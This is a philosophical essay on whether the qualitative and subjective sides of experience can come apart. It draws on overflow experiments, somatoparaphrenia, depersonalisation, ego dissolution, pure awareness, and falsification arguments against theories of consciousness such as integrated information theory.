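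In ordinary cases, experience and access occur together, which fits Dennett's theory as well as Block's. For evidence, Block therefore relies on cases of overflow, where he thinks a large capacity for experience and a small capacity for access match different mechanisms in the brain. But if Sperling's observers experienced only a general impression of letters, there is no large capacity for experience to match with a mechanism.

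Block illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment from Hilary Putnam. A patient whose brain hemispheres have been disconnected denies seeing something. Surgeons restore the connection, and the patient now says he remembers seeing it. He may have seen it, or the memory may be false. Amir and colleagues' participants are in a similar position when the noise stops. Their evidence is better than the patient's because they also had to identify the noise, but unconscious information could have helped them do that.

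### What no-report designs remove

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by not asking for reports. In binocular rivalry, for example, a viewer's eye movements can reveal which of the two pictures she is seeing. The researchers first compare her eye movements with her reports. Then they let her watch without responding and use her eye movements to infer when the picture she sees changes.

This removes the button press, along with preparing for it and deciding which button to press, all of which may activate the front of the brain.

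However, the viewer can still notice that the picture has changed, think about it and remember it. The researchers also use her earlier reports to interpret her eye movements, and they assume that the relation between the two stays the same when she stops reporting. Block (2019) argues that the dispute about whether consciousness depends on the front or back of the brain is really about whether it is cognitive or perceptual. Results from a viewer who is thinking about what she sees, even without reporting it, don't help to decide that question.

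Block therefore proposed a "no-cognition" design, meant to remove both thinking about the experience and reporting it. Amir and colleagues object that it separates experience from attention but not from access. Access requires only that a content be ready for use, so removing the report can leave access intact. Searle's complaint about rivalry experiments also applies, because the viewer remains conscious throughout.

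### Is subjectivity a kind of access?

Signorelli and colleagues think their model explains why experiments haven't entirely separated phenomenal from access consciousness. The explanation works only if subjectivity matches access, which they assume without argument.

Dennett would be content to identify subjectivity with access. According to *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness*, global workspace theory also sets out to explain access and tends to treat raw experience as the same thing. Arguments can also rely on this assumption without stating it. Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued that the primary visual cortex isn't part of the basis of visual experience, because it doesn't send signals directly to the frontal cortex. Block points out that this follows only if the function of visual experience is to directly guide reasoning and decisions.

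Philosophers who believe in for-me-ness needn't accept the match. Block agrees that people are in some sense aware of every experience they have, which he calls "Awareness" with a capital A, and he considers what this could be. Ernest Sosa thinks that we experience our experiences only in the way that we smile our smiles, which requires no noticing. On another view, close to Kriegel's, each experience includes an awareness of itself. Neither account requires the kind of access needed to report an experience. A mouse can be conscious of some cheese without attending to, or thinking about, its own visual sensations.

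David Chalmers describes something similar in a passage quoted in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (Shabasson, 2024). Chalmers says that a subject can't have a red experience without some intimate epistemic contact with it. Since this contact comes with simply having the experience, an observer would have had it for every letter she experienced, including those she forgot before she could name them.

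Another reason to doubt the match is that Block defines access by what a content does, and McClelland explains that subjective character doesn't seem definable that way. The match might still hold, but as a discovery about what subjectivity is. *How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"* lists readiness to report and being "for-me" as two separate things people might mean when they say an experience is like something.

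Someone who rejects the match could look for other tests. *Smelling phenomenal* (Young 2014) points out that the phrase "what it is like for the subject" already implies that the subject is aware in some way, so an experiment that defines experience this way can't show that a quality occurred without awareness. Young instead defines a notion of experience that leaves out awareness, and looks for it in smell. People begin to sniff unpleasant odours more weakly about 150 milliseconds after the smell arrives, but people who have lost their sense of smell don't. Young takes such responses to show that a smell can be unpleasant for someone who can't report it. A unitarist will answer, as with masked colours, that the sniff shows only that the nose and brain have registered the odour.

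The match also creates a problem for Signorelli and colleagues. If subjectivity is access, and Amir and colleagues' participants really did experience the noise without access to it, then its hissing quality occurred without subjectivity, and the two aren't co-defined. If subjectivity isn't access, the experiment doesn't count against co-definition, but then Signorelli and colleagues can't cite the failures of similar experiments as evidence for it.

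### How much the failures are worth

Even if we assume that subjectivity is access, experiments have not completely separated experience from access. Co-definition predicted this result, but the result supports co-definition only to the extent that it was less likely under rival theories.

These experiments hardly favor co-definition, the view that quality and subjectivity are defined together, because most of its rivals also lead us to expect what researchers have found. Dennett's theory implies that experience and access can't be separated, and it doesn't need to define quality and subjectivity together. Block thinks that experience and access can be separated, but he also expects experiments to look inconclusive, because researchers depend on reports and reports depend on access.

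To see what this means, give the results so far a probability of 0.95 if co-definition is true and 0.90 if it is false. These figures are only illustrative. By Bayes's theorem, someone who began by thinking that the two possibilities were equally likely should now give co-definition a probability of

0.95 × 0.5 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.514.

Her confidence has risen from 50 to about 51 per cent. If she had started at 20 per cent, she would now be at 21. But if the results had a probability of only 0.30 without co-definition, her confidence would have risen from 50 to 76 per cent.

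More results of the same kind wouldn't help much either. On the first set of figures, it would take about 20 independent failures to separate experience and access to reach odds of three to one. Real experiments aren't independent, since nearly all of them rely on reports, and whatever makes one fail will probably make the next fail too.

A success would change her confidence more. The same figures give a complete separation a probability of 0.05 if co-definition is true and 0.10 if it is false, so one convincing case would reduce her confidence in co-definition from 50 to 33 per cent. These calculations all assume that subjectivity is access. Without that assumption, the two probabilities are equal, and neither failures nor successes should change her confidence in co-definition.

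## Reports of experience without ownership, without a self or without content

If subjectivity isn't access, the experiments on unreported letters and unnoticed sounds can't show whether quality and subjectivity can be separated. An experience without a subject would show that they can, and so would a subject with no particular experience. Some people report having had one or the other. A stroke patient may feel a touch in a hand that she believes is her niece's, and a patient with schizophrenia may say that a thought in his mind belongs to a television presenter. People who take psychedelics or meditate sometimes say that experience went on with nobody there to have it, or that they were aware without being aware of anything.

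### A touch on the niece's hand

In *somatoparaphrenia*, a person insists that one of her limbs belongs to someone else. The limb is usually on the left, and the cause is usually damage to the right side of the brain. Lane and Liang (2010), in *Mental ownership and higher-order thought*, cite an estimate that up to 8 per cent of people with a recent right-hemisphere stroke have it.

The best-known case is FB, a woman whom Bottini, Bisiach and colleagues examined after a stroke had paralysed her left side, and described in *Feeling touches in someone else's hand* (2002). She reported nothing when they touched her left hand, which she said was her niece's. According to the review *Have I Been Touched?* (2024), they then asked FB to close her eyes and told her that they would touch her right hand, her left hand or her niece's hand. When they announced the niece's hand, they really touched FB's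 own left hand. She kept missing touches announced as touches to her left hand, but correctly reported those announced as touches to her niece's.

The parts of her brain that process touch must still have been working. Bottini and colleagues think that FB's belief about the hand conflicted with her ability to feel touches on it, and that their instruction briefly removed the conflict. But someone who believes that a hand is her niece's can honestly deny that anyone has touched her own left hand, so the instruction may have changed how FB understood the question as well as what she felt.

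Caleb Liang and Timothy Lane used the case against Rosenthal's higher-order theory, on which a sensation is conscious because the person has a thought that she is in that state. Rosenthal allows that people can be badly wrong about themselves. A man who thinks he is Barack Obama is still thinking about himself, though. Rosenthal holds that nobody can represent her own conscious pain as belonging to someone else, and he calls this the *thin immunity principle*. Liang and Lane argue as follows:

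1. When FB expected a touch on her niece's hand, she consciously felt it.
2. The thought that made this sensation conscious did not represent FB as the one who had it.
3. So a sensation can be conscious without the person representing it as hers, and the principle is false.

Rosenthal replied that "ownership" can mean either whose sensation it is or where the sensation seems to be. People who feel pain in an amputated leg are wrong about where the pain is, but they have no doubt about who is in pain. He thinks FB was likewise aware of her own sensation, which merely seemed to be in her niece's hand. He also said it was unclear what it would mean for a sensation to be present to someone without her being aware of it as hers.

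Lane and Liang answer that the location of a sensation is part of *what* a person feels, whereas ownership concerns *who* feels it, so Rosenthal can't explain ownership by location. They add that higher-order thoughts can be wrong about nearly everything else, and can even represent a sensation that doesn't exist, so it seems arbitrary to say that they can never get the owner wrong. Rosenthal would answer that the thought doesn't have to work out who the owner is. He thinks it picks out the owner automatically, just as the word "I" refers to whoever uses it, however confused she is.

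The second step is the weak point in Liang and Lane's argument. FB's answers show where she felt the touches, but not whose feelings she took them to be. Lane and Liang would have liked a clinician to ask her, "Are you sure it is you who is feeling your niece's sensation?" Without an answer, Rosenthal's reading seems at least as natural as theirs, since FB herself said she felt something.

Other patients make it clearer that somatoparaphrenia separates feeling touch on a limb from the sense of owning it. *Have I Been Touched?* describes work by Moro and colleagues, who moved two patients' disowned arms to the side of space that their strokes had not affected. The patients could then report touches on the arms but still disowned them. *Welcoming back my arm*, a study of touch after stroke, notes that many other stroke patients lose feeling in an arm without disowning it. The review *Acquisition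 of Ownership Illusion with Self-Disownership in Neurological Patients* includes a man who stopped feeling that any of his body was his after surgeons removed a brain tumour, although his bodily sensations were intact.

This is a real double dissociation, but it is between touch and body ownership. When a patient feels a touch on an arm she disowns, the touch is still there for her.

Ownership of the body can nevertheless affect what a person feels. Pisoni, Fossataro and colleagues (2025), in *Body ownership gates tactile awareness by reshaping the somatosensory functional connectivity*, showed this in healthy people with the *rubber hand illusion*. An experimenter strokes a visible fake hand and the person's own hidden hand in time, until the fake hand feels like part of the person's body. A robot then touched one of the two hands, and 14 people rated how strongly they felt the touch, from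 0 to 20. They felt touches on their real hand less strongly after strokes in time than after strokes out of time. They also reported more feeling when they saw the robot touch only the rubber hand.

In a second group of 14, Pisoni and colleagues measured how strongly the brain's main touch area communicated with other regions. This communication increased for touches on the rubber hand and decreased for touches on the real one, just as the ratings had. They acknowledge that stroking in time and out of time may also affect attention and expectation differently. If ownership is responsible, a disorder of ownership may also change the quality of a touch, which would make it harder to find a patient who has lost ownership but whose touch feels exactly as it did before.

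### Needing a second step to know who is seeing

A few people report that their vision seems unowned. Lane (2012), in *Toward an explanatory framework for mental ownership*, discusses DP, a man of 23 who complained of "double visions" that had started on a long flight, when his heart raced and he was afraid of suffocating. When he looked at a new object, he saw it normally, not doubled, but needed a second step to become aware that he was the one seeing it. Doctors examined him over the following year and found no psychiatric illness, but a scan showed low energy use in brain areas that help people recognise and locate objects.

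Lane thinks that DP *hosted* the visual experience before he *owned* it. He compares this with seeing fear in another person's eyes, when you are aware of a fear that isn't yours. If he is right, DP's case is a problem for the view that every perception comes with a built-in sense of being one's own. Lane accepts the need for caution with a single patient, but notes that a patient in the literature on psychosis also described the feeling that an experience was his own as arriving a split second late.

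The comparison with fear goes too far. You can see that someone is afraid without feeling any fear, whereas DP says that he saw everything normally and only afterwards recognized that he was the one seeing it.

Lane's other main case is JJ, a woman who had switched since childhood between two states that she called "me" and "it". She learned to control the switch at 16, and used "it" for designing and "me" for managing her garden shop. Recordings of her brain waves suggested that the left half of her brain was dominant in one state and the right half in the other. Lane suggests that, from her point of view, the experiences she had as "it" may have belonged to someone else. But she had no gaps in her memory between the two states and could choose which one to be in, so it's at least as likely that she was one subject with an unusual way of describing her moods and skills.

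### Pains and thoughts that seem to be someone else's

People with *depersonalisation*, which often accompanies severe depression, feel detached from their own experiences. Psychiatrists know about it from interviews and patients' writing. Guillot quotes a patient who felt a pain "as if it were somebody else's", and another who imagined life as a film and asked who was watching it. In *Cotard syndrome*, the extreme, delusional form of depersonalisation, some patients say they are dead, and many avoid the word "I".

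The philosopher Alexandre Billon thinks these patients show that experience can lack subjective character. Guillot finds this hard to accept, because subjective character is supposed to be what makes something an experience. She distinguishes for-me-ness (awareness of the experience), me-ness (awareness of oneself) and mineness (awareness of the experience as one's own). In her view, depersonalised patients have lost me-ness and mineness but still have for-me-ness, because they can report a pain directly, in a way that nobody else could.

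Patients with schizophrenia sometimes report *thought insertion*, in which a thought occurs in their mind but seems to be someone else's. One patient described looking out of the window and having the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews come into their mind, as if he were flashing pictures onto a screen. These patients use "I" normally and don't complain that they themselves are missing, so Guillot thinks they have lost only mineness.

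| Guillot's description | For-me-ness | Me-ness | Mineness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experience | Present | Present | Present |
| Thought insertion | Present | Present | Absent |
| Depersonalisation and Cotard syndrome | Present | Absent | Absent |

On other accounts of thought insertion, the patient doesn't lose ownership of the thought. On the most common of these, she feels that the thought is hers but not that she produced it. On another, she can't endorse its content. Supporters of these accounts argue that the patient must still own the thought, because she has first-person access to it. Guillot replies that first-person access is for-me-ness, which can remain when mineness is lost.

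Philosophers also disagree about how literally to take what patients say. *Finding Out What the Speaker is Saying* questions the established view in psychiatry that patients with inserted thoughts literally mean that someone has put an object inside their heads. Guillot says that these conditions need much more detailed study, but that her interpretation shows at least that the three features *could* occur separately.

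Depersonalised patients tend to say "as if" and "it almost feels like", so they don't seem to believe that their pains are really someone else's. Billon infers that they are missing a feeling they used to have. This inference is a problem for Howell and Thompson, who doubt that ordinary experience contains any such feeling. They could reply that depersonalisation adds a feeling of strangeness, and that patients describe it as a loss because they have no better words. Patients might not be able to tell whether they have gained a feeling or lost one.

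Several philosophers agree with Guillot that something subjective survives. *Thought insertion and the minimal self* distinguishes the fact that each experience belongs to one person's first-person point of view from the feeling that it does, and allows that thought insertion might remove only the feeling. Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, argues that inserted thoughts feel intrusive only because they occur in the patient's own stream of consciousness. Gennaro, in *Cotard syndrome, self-awareness, and I-concepts*, defends the higher-order theory against objections based on these disorders and somatoparaphrenia. The theory requires patients to have thoughts about themselves, and even someone who says "I am dead" seems to have one.

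Guillot's cases are good evidence that an experience can be for someone who doesn't feel that it is hers. They can't show that for-me-ness always survives, because by her test anyone who can describe their present experience directly has for-me-ness, so nobody could describe losing it while the loss was happening.

### Experience with nobody there

People who report *ego dissolution* say that the self disappeared but experience continued. Most of the evidence is testimony given afterwards. The psychiatrist Rick Strassman, for example, collected reports from people to whom he had given the fast-acting psychedelic DMT. One of them, Sean, described seeing a bright yellow-white light and becoming part of it. He said that he was "devoid of self", with no thought, time or space, and nobody inside or outside. He also remembered stillness and ecstasy.

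Meditators describe something similar. In a report that Coseru quotes from Thomas Metzinger's 2024 collection, a mindfulness practitioner says that the contents of the experience stayed exactly the same, but the distinction between self and world disappeared, along with the "I" that had been experiencing, choosing and thinking.

If these reports are accurate, they seem to describe a felt quality that no subject feels, which Searle and Strawson think is impossible. The reports describe bright light and ecstatic stillness with nobody present. Coseru counts Metzinger and Millière among those who think such states lack for-me-ness.

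But Sean lost several things at once, including his sense of where he was, of time passing, of thinking, and of being separate from what he saw. These all concern his awareness of *himself*, or me-ness. His description therefore fits Guillot's account of depersonalisation, though he found the experience blissful and her patients found it distressing. The light was still there for Sean in a way that it wasn't for Strassman, who could watch him but saw no light.

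A defender of for-me-ness in Zahavi and Kriegel's sense can say the same. If, as they hold, nobody could find it as a separate item, then Sean's failure to find anyone there is no evidence that it had gone. This protects their view from Sean's report, but it also means that reports of a vivid sense of self can't support their view.

### Awareness of nothing in particular

Some people report that the contents of experience disappeared too. Philip Sullivan, a psychiatrist who suffered a head injury in a car accident, remembered "something" that was different from nothing. He thought the nearest word was "awareness", but it had no "I" as subject and no content as object. A practitioner of transcendental meditation described a silence with no thought, activity or perception.

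Metzinger calls this kind of state *minimal phenomenal experience*, a term that he took over from the philosopher Jennifer Windt. He wants a description precise enough for scientists to build a model of the simplest kind of consciousness. As Coseru reports it, the description has six parts:

- *Wakefulness*: the person is awake.
- *Low complexity*: the experience has very little content.
- *Self-luminosity*: awareness seems to reveal itself, without anything else to light it up.
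- *Introspective availability*: the person can notice the state.
- *Epistemicity*: it feels like knowing something, with a sense of confidence.
- *Transparency or opacity*: the state can seem to be simply how things are, or it can seem to be a state of mind.

The feeling of knowing matters to Metzinger's argument because it differs from knowledge. A meditator may feel certain that she has discovered the true nature of consciousness, or of her own self, but be wrong.

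Alex Gamma and Metzinger published a questionnaire study of these experiences in 2021. Meditators answered 92 questions online, in one of five languages, about an experience of pure awareness. Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were usable. Gamma and Metzinger looked for groups of questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. They settled on 12, which they called factors and gave names such as "Peace, Bliss and Silence", "Wakeful Presence", "Luminosity", "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness" and "Witness Consciousness". Together, the factors accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers.

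More than half of the variation was therefore unexplained, so the meditators may not all have been describing the same kind of state. They had also volunteered for a study of pure awareness, and many practised in traditions that teach people to expect it and how to talk about it. Coseru makes this point about meditators' reports in general. Sullivan's accident is a useful comparison because he wasn't trying to reach such a state.

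Newer research focuses more on the brain. Coseru cites a 2024 study in which Yang and colleagues linked deep states of meditative absorption to pathways between the brainstem and the thalamus. Researchers associate these pathways with a unified field of consciousness and a unified self. Such work may eventually show how these states arise, but scientists still need a meditator's description to know which state she was in.

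Pure awareness seems to have a quality of its own, though a very plain one. Qualitative character needn't be a colour or a sound, and a state that feels peaceful, clear and silent feels different from tasting a lemon.

This also helps Polák and Marvan, because a pure awareness with no quality at all would refute their model. If pure awareness always comes with peace or clarity, they can say that consciousness had a quality to work on.

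### Coseru's dilemma

Coseru presents a dilemma for those who think that states like these have no subject. If the states have some subjective feature, they aren't really subjectless, and we need an account of what that feature is like. If they have none, there is nothing it is like to be in them, so they would be unconscious, and someone who remembers bliss must be mistaken.

Coseru thinks the dilemma looks hard only to people who have already decided that these states have no felt character. He holds that all consciousness is *reflexive*, meaning that anyone who is aware of something is also aware of that awareness, without reflecting on it. Sean could lose his sense of self, place and time and still have this reflexive awareness. Coseru borrows a comparison from the Jesuit philosopher Bernard Lonergan, who said that people watching a parade don't have to join it to be present to themselves.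 On this view, pure awareness has no objects but still has a subjective side and a phenomenal character.

Coseru admits that he needs a separate argument that subjectless experience can't occur, because weak evidence for it doesn't show that it's impossible. He thinks some conscious states could in principle lack subjectivity if what makes a state conscious is a separate thought about it, its availability for reasoning, or its representation of itself, but not if consciousness is reflexive by nature. So the reports alone don't settle whether subjectless experience is possible, and someone who starts with a different theory of consciousness can interpret them differently.

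Metzinger rejects the second half of the dilemma. Following Dennett, he warns that many philosophers' inability to imagine consciousness without self-consciousness doesn't show that one requires the other. He adds that even the self that feels certain of its own existence might be an appearance. Coseru replies that you can be wrong about what you are seeing, and even about whether you are seeing or hallucinating, but not about being conscious.

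That reply misses Metzinger's main point. He agrees that the experience occurs but doubts that it has to include a subject. You can be certain of the first claim without being certain of the second.

The dilemma depends on what counts as a "subjective feature". For Millière, a state is *for* someone when it contributes to what things are like for that person and for nobody else. A state that lacked for-me-ness in this sense would be like nothing, as Coseru says. But Metzinger could accept that pure awareness has for-me-ness with little change to his view, because for-me-ness in this sense involves no feeling of self.

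If a subjective feature must be an awareness of the experience, as Coseru and Kriegel think, then the second half of the dilemma is no longer obvious. A state could contribute to what things are like for someone without her also being aware of the state. Coseru would have to show that this is impossible, and he can't do so by citing reports of pure awareness.

There is one state for which the second half of the dilemma may simply be true. Buddhist texts describe an advanced attainment called *nirodha-samāpatti*, in which perception and feeling stop. From the outside, the meditator looks like someone who has just died, except that the body stays warm. Buddhist philosophers disagreed about how anyone could come back from it:

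- The Vaibhāṣika school held that consciousness stops completely, and that the last conscious moment before it can still cause the first one afterwards.
- The Sautrāntika school thought that the living body, with its senses intact, carries the seeds of later consciousness.
- The Yogācāra school thought that a storehouse consciousness continues underneath.

Coseru agrees with those who think that some awareness continues during cessation, since otherwise the meditator couldn't recognise that it had happened, or that it had happened to her. This isn't convincing. People who wake from a general anaesthetic know that they have lost two hours because they remember the operating theatre and can see a clock. Their brains kept their memories while they were aware of nothing. A meditator could work out in the same way that she had had a cessation, even if there was nothing it was like to undergo it.

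### Remembering an experience that was nobody's

Sean says that *he* was devoid of self, which sounds like a contradiction. Coseru notes that even descriptions of completely empty meditation use the word "one". He argues that nobody could report such an experience unless it had been given to a subject, so anyone who reports it presupposes the subject they deny.

Grammar alone can't establish this, because English sentences need subjects, and we say "it is raining" without thinking that something rains. The more serious version of the argument is about memory. Sean remembers the light as something that happened to him, so it seems that the experience must have been his own at the time.

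Millière explains how a memory could feel like yours even if the original experience included no feeling of being yours, although he is discussing ordinary memories and not ego dissolution. When you remember a concert, the memory includes a feeling that it comes from your own past. Recent research suggests that the brain produces this feeling during recall, by using cues such as how detailed the memory is to work out whether you were there or only heard about the concert. The brain also rebuilds the scene to some extent, as it does when you imagine things.

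This defeats Coseru's argument about Sean, but it doesn't make the opposite conclusion any safer. If the brain can add a sense of ownership during recall, a memory can also leave out something that was there. Sean might have had a faint sense of himself throughout and failed to remember it, especially if the light and the ecstasy were overwhelming. His report is good evidence that something very unusual happened to his sense of self, but poor evidence about whether the experience had the much thinner feature that philosophers call for-me-ness.

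Researchers could try to avoid relying on memory by questioning people during the state. But understanding the question, considering the experience and answering may bring back the self-awareness that the researcher is asking about, much as opening the door turns on the light in Howell and Thompson's refrigerator analogy. DP and the depersonalised patients can describe their condition while they have it, but they are also the people whose experiences are most clearly still there for them.

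### Do ego dissolution and pure awareness make a double dissociation?

If ego dissolution were quality without a subject, and pure awareness were a subject without quality, together they would show that the qualitative and subjective sides of experience are distinct. The patients HM and KF seemed to show the same about short-term and long-term memory.

Pure awareness and ego dissolution don't work as a pair of opposite cases, and the problem is plainer with pure awareness. Sullivan said that his awareness had no "I" as its subject, so if we take him at his word, it lacked both a subject and content. Gamma and Metzinger's meditators also describe peace, bliss and luminosity, which are ways of feeling. In the case of ego dissolution, Sean clearly reports a felt quality, but he describes losing awareness of himself, and we can't tell from his memory whether the experience was for him.

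The reports do support a different double dissociation, between a sense of self and the ordinary contents of experience. The mindfulness practitioner lost the "I" but kept the contents. The transcendental meditator, at an early stage, had no thoughts or perceptions but recognised the silence as "the essence of my own self". That sense of individuality dissolved only later.

This evidence is much weaker than KF's scores on a memory test, because it comes from two people from different traditions describing their memories in the language of those traditions. If it holds up, it separates me-ness from thoughts and perceptions. Guillot had already argued that an experience can be for someone who isn't aware of herself, so she would expect the mindfulness practitioner's report. Her account also allows someone to be aware of herself in a silence.

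## What defining the two together does to tests of theories of consciousness

A meditator may lose her sense of self while the rest of her experience stays the same, but researchers rarely test theories of consciousness on such cases. They usually study what a person sees, and whether she sees it at all. Suppose Ana looks at a screen while lying in a brain scanner, and according to some theory, the scan means that she is experiencing a face. The experimenter asks what she sees, she says "a house", and he infers that she is experiencing a house. The prediction and the inference don't match, so either the theory is wrong or Ana's answer was a poor guide to her experience.

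The experimenter can't observe the experience, so he can only compare two indirect estimates of it. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, put this procedure into mathematical form and found a dilemma. If the two estimates can vary independently, the theory is false before anyone tests it, but if one estimate fixes the other, no test could count against the theory.

### Prediction and inference

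The formal scheme has three sets, with maps between them:

- *P* is the set of physical systems that an experimenter could have tested, each in a particular state.
- *O* is the set of datasets that measurements could produce. The map *obs* leads from a system to its possible datasets.
- *E* is the set of experiences that the theory recognises. The map *pred* leads from a dataset to the experience, or range of experiences, that the theory predicts. The map *inf* leads from the same dataset to the one experience that the experimenter infers.

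A dataset *o* has an internal part, such as Ana's scan, and a report part, such as her answer. Predictions normally use the internal part, and inferences use the report. A mismatch occurs when the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, or *inf*(*o*) ∉ *pred*(*o*).

Suppose that the internal data and the reports are *independent*, so that any internal data could occur with any report. Kleiner and Hoel then argue as follows:

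1. Any informative theory makes at least two predictions that exclude each other. Otherwise the scan would make no difference.
2. Take a system that gives a certain report. By independence, another system gives the same report but has internal data that lead to an incompatible prediction. Swapping one system for the other is a *substitution*.
3. The experimenter infers the same experience in both systems, because he goes by the report.
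4. That experience can't agree with both predictions, so at least one of the systems produces a mismatch.
5. The same reasoning applies to every possible report. So either the theory is false or every inference from a report is wrong.

Suppose instead that the reports determine the internal data in every conceivable dataset. Kleiner and Hoel call this *strict dependence*, and behaviourism is the simplest example. If being in pain just is behaving as if one were in pain, then the prediction and the inference use the same data and must match. An experimenter could list every possible pairing of the two before testing anybody, so the experiment would add nothing.

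Suppose a theory says that Ana experiences a face exactly when her brain produces a certain signal. The signal may be present or absent, and Ana may say yes or no when asked whether she sees a face. Two of the four conceivable combinations are mismatches, in which she says yes without the signal or no with it. If the signal and the report are independent, some system produces each combination, including the mismatches. If the theory defines the signal as whatever makes Ana say yes, the mismatches are inconceivable. A good theory would need mismatches to be conceivable but not to occur. Kleiner and Hoel call relations that are neither independent nor strictly dependent *lenient dependency*, and say that they know of no theory or testing method that provides it.

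They also explain why physicists don't face this problem. A physicist studying how temperature depends on the motion of molecules can measure the motion separately from the temperature, using a thermometer that responds to the temperature itself. In the usual approach to consciousness, the physical state of the brain determines both the scan and the report, and nobody has an instrument that responds to the experience itself.

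### Two tollbooths

Kleiner and Hoel's result generalises an argument against *integrated information theory*. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole. A number called Φ measures this, and Φ is zero for any system in which signals travel only forwards. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this makes the theory very hard to test, because a *recurrent* network, in which signals loop back, can be "unfolded" into a *feedforward* network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The feedforward network has a Φ of zero even if the recurrent one has a high Φ.

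Supporters of the theory had already accepted that such twins are possible. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch wrote that a feedforward system could in principle behave just like a human being over a limited time, but would have zero Φ and be a "perfect" zombie.

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, designed a pair of twin circuits simple enough to build on a table. Each operates a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. Counting to eight requires eight internal states, which the circuit can store as three binary digits. Whether the circuit has feedback depends on which three-digit code stands for each state. The codes below are simpler than Hanson and Walker's but illustrate the point.

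| Quarters received | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code without feedback | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| Code with feedback | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |

Both codes return to 000 at the eighth quarter, and the barrier lifts. In the code without feedback, the right-hand digit changes with every coin. The middle digit changes if the right-hand digit was 1, and the left-hand digit changes if both of the others were 1, so influence runs only from right to left. In the code with feedback, the right-hand digit becomes 1 if the other two digits match and 0 if they differ. The left-hand digit copies the middle one whenever the right-hand digit is 0, so influence runs both ways.

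A driver can't tell the two tollbooths apart, so an experimenter who infers experience from what the barrier does must infer the same for both, whether that is some awareness or none. Hanson and Walker calculated that Φ is above zero in every state of their circuit with feedback and zero for the circuit without it, so at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) uses twins with equal numbers of states to argue that Φ can't be a measure of how efficiently a system does its work. The two tollbooths are also the same size, since both use three digits. This matters because a feedforward twin is usually much larger than the original, and in those cases a difference in Φ could be explained as a difference in efficiency.

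The experimenter could open the box and infer experiences from the digits instead of from the barrier. Integrated information theory also bases its predictions on the digits, so the inference would agree with the prediction automatically. Hanson and Walker conclude that the theory is false if experimenters rely on behaviour and unfalsifiable if they rely on the internal code.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many trials it takes to distinguish a recurrent network of four noisy units from a feedforward chain with the same input–output behaviour at the moment of response. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. No number of trials using only inputs and outputs could tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units did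 so in about four. Internal recordings can therefore show a researcher which network she has, but not whether either network is conscious.

Even a researcher who can see inside a system may struggle to measure its Φ. He et al. found that Φ can drop abruptly, with a tiny change in one unit's reliability reducing it from 1.13 bits to 0.33.

### Can a theory escape?

Ganesh (2020) replied in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that a substitution can change a system's internal data without changing what a theory predicts. A *functionalist* theory, on which experience depends on the pattern of relations among a system's states, makes the same prediction for both tollbooths because both go through the same cycle of eight states. Ganesh concluded that independence alone does not falsify a theory. Kleiner and Hoel's theorem holds as they stated it, because they define independence so strongly that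 any internal data can go with any report. But Ganesh is right that the theorem applies only to theories that meet this definition.

Erik Hoel answered that such theories can avoid one side of the dilemma only by being subject to the other. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) relies on the fact that any function a computer can calculate has a shortest program that calculates it. Suppose a program is conscious according to a theory, and someone replaces it with the shortest program that gives the same outputs. Experimenters infer consciousness from outputs, so their inference stays the same. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches that inference. If the prediction never changes, it depends only on the outputs, as the experimenters' inference does, and Hoel calls the theory trivial.

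The second half of this argument has a gap. A program's function covers what it would do in every situation, but an experimenter sees what it does in only a few. A theory based on the whole function could therefore predict an experience that the observed outputs seem to contradict. Hoel relies on a similar difference, between all possible behaviour and a single observation, when he defends the theories he prefers.

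Some theories hold that consciousness requires continual learning. A fixed lookup table always gives the same response to the same input, so it can't stand in for something that changes with each experience. Hoel concludes that such theories can be testable, and that large language models are not conscious, because they stay fixed after training. A critic could have the lookup table respond to a record of everything that has happened so far as well as to the current input. Hoel says that this changes the input, so the table is no longer a proper substitute. However, an observer who went only by behaviour would not notice the difference.

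Other replies reject the idea that only outputs matter. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that unfolding preserves what happens at a system's boundary but not the mechanism inside it. This is true and gives a theorist a reason to treat the twins differently, but she still needs evidence that the difference in mechanism is a difference in experience.

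Supporters of integrated information theory have appealed to first-person experience, since each of us knows that we are conscious without watching our own behaviour. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that the theory undermines this appeal. If consciousness can change while everything measurable stays the same, it has no effect on what people report, including the reports about their own consciousness that the theory starts from.

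A more modest reply is to test theories only on people, whose brains are alike and whose reports are usually reliable. A researcher could then test a theory on Ana without first explaining the tollbooth. Kleiner and Hoel object that the researcher would have to ignore an animal that behaved as if it were in pain whenever the theory predicted that it felt none. They also think substitutions are probably possible within human brains, for example with magnetic pulses, but they don't describe one that changes a theory's prediction but leaves every report the same. Until someone does, human experiments can still provide evidence, though weaker evidence about minds very unlike ours.

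### What co-definition changes

If quality and subjectivity are co-defined, then *E*, the set of possible experiences, contains red-for-Ana and sourness-for-Ben, but no felt red that is for nobody and no subject with a wholly empty experience. This doesn't determine how experiences relate to brain scans or reports, so a theory that includes co-definition can still make risky predictions. For example, such a theory might imply that Ana is seeing red when she says she is seeing green.

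Co-definition itself is harder to test. Both *pred* and *inf* map only to experiences in the set that the theory allows. If that set excludes separated experiences, no result can indicate one, however odd the patient's report. A fair test would need a larger set that included the disputed cases, and a way to infer that one of them had occurred. A report can't easily show that a felt quality occurred without a subject, since describing the quality suggests that it was there for the person.

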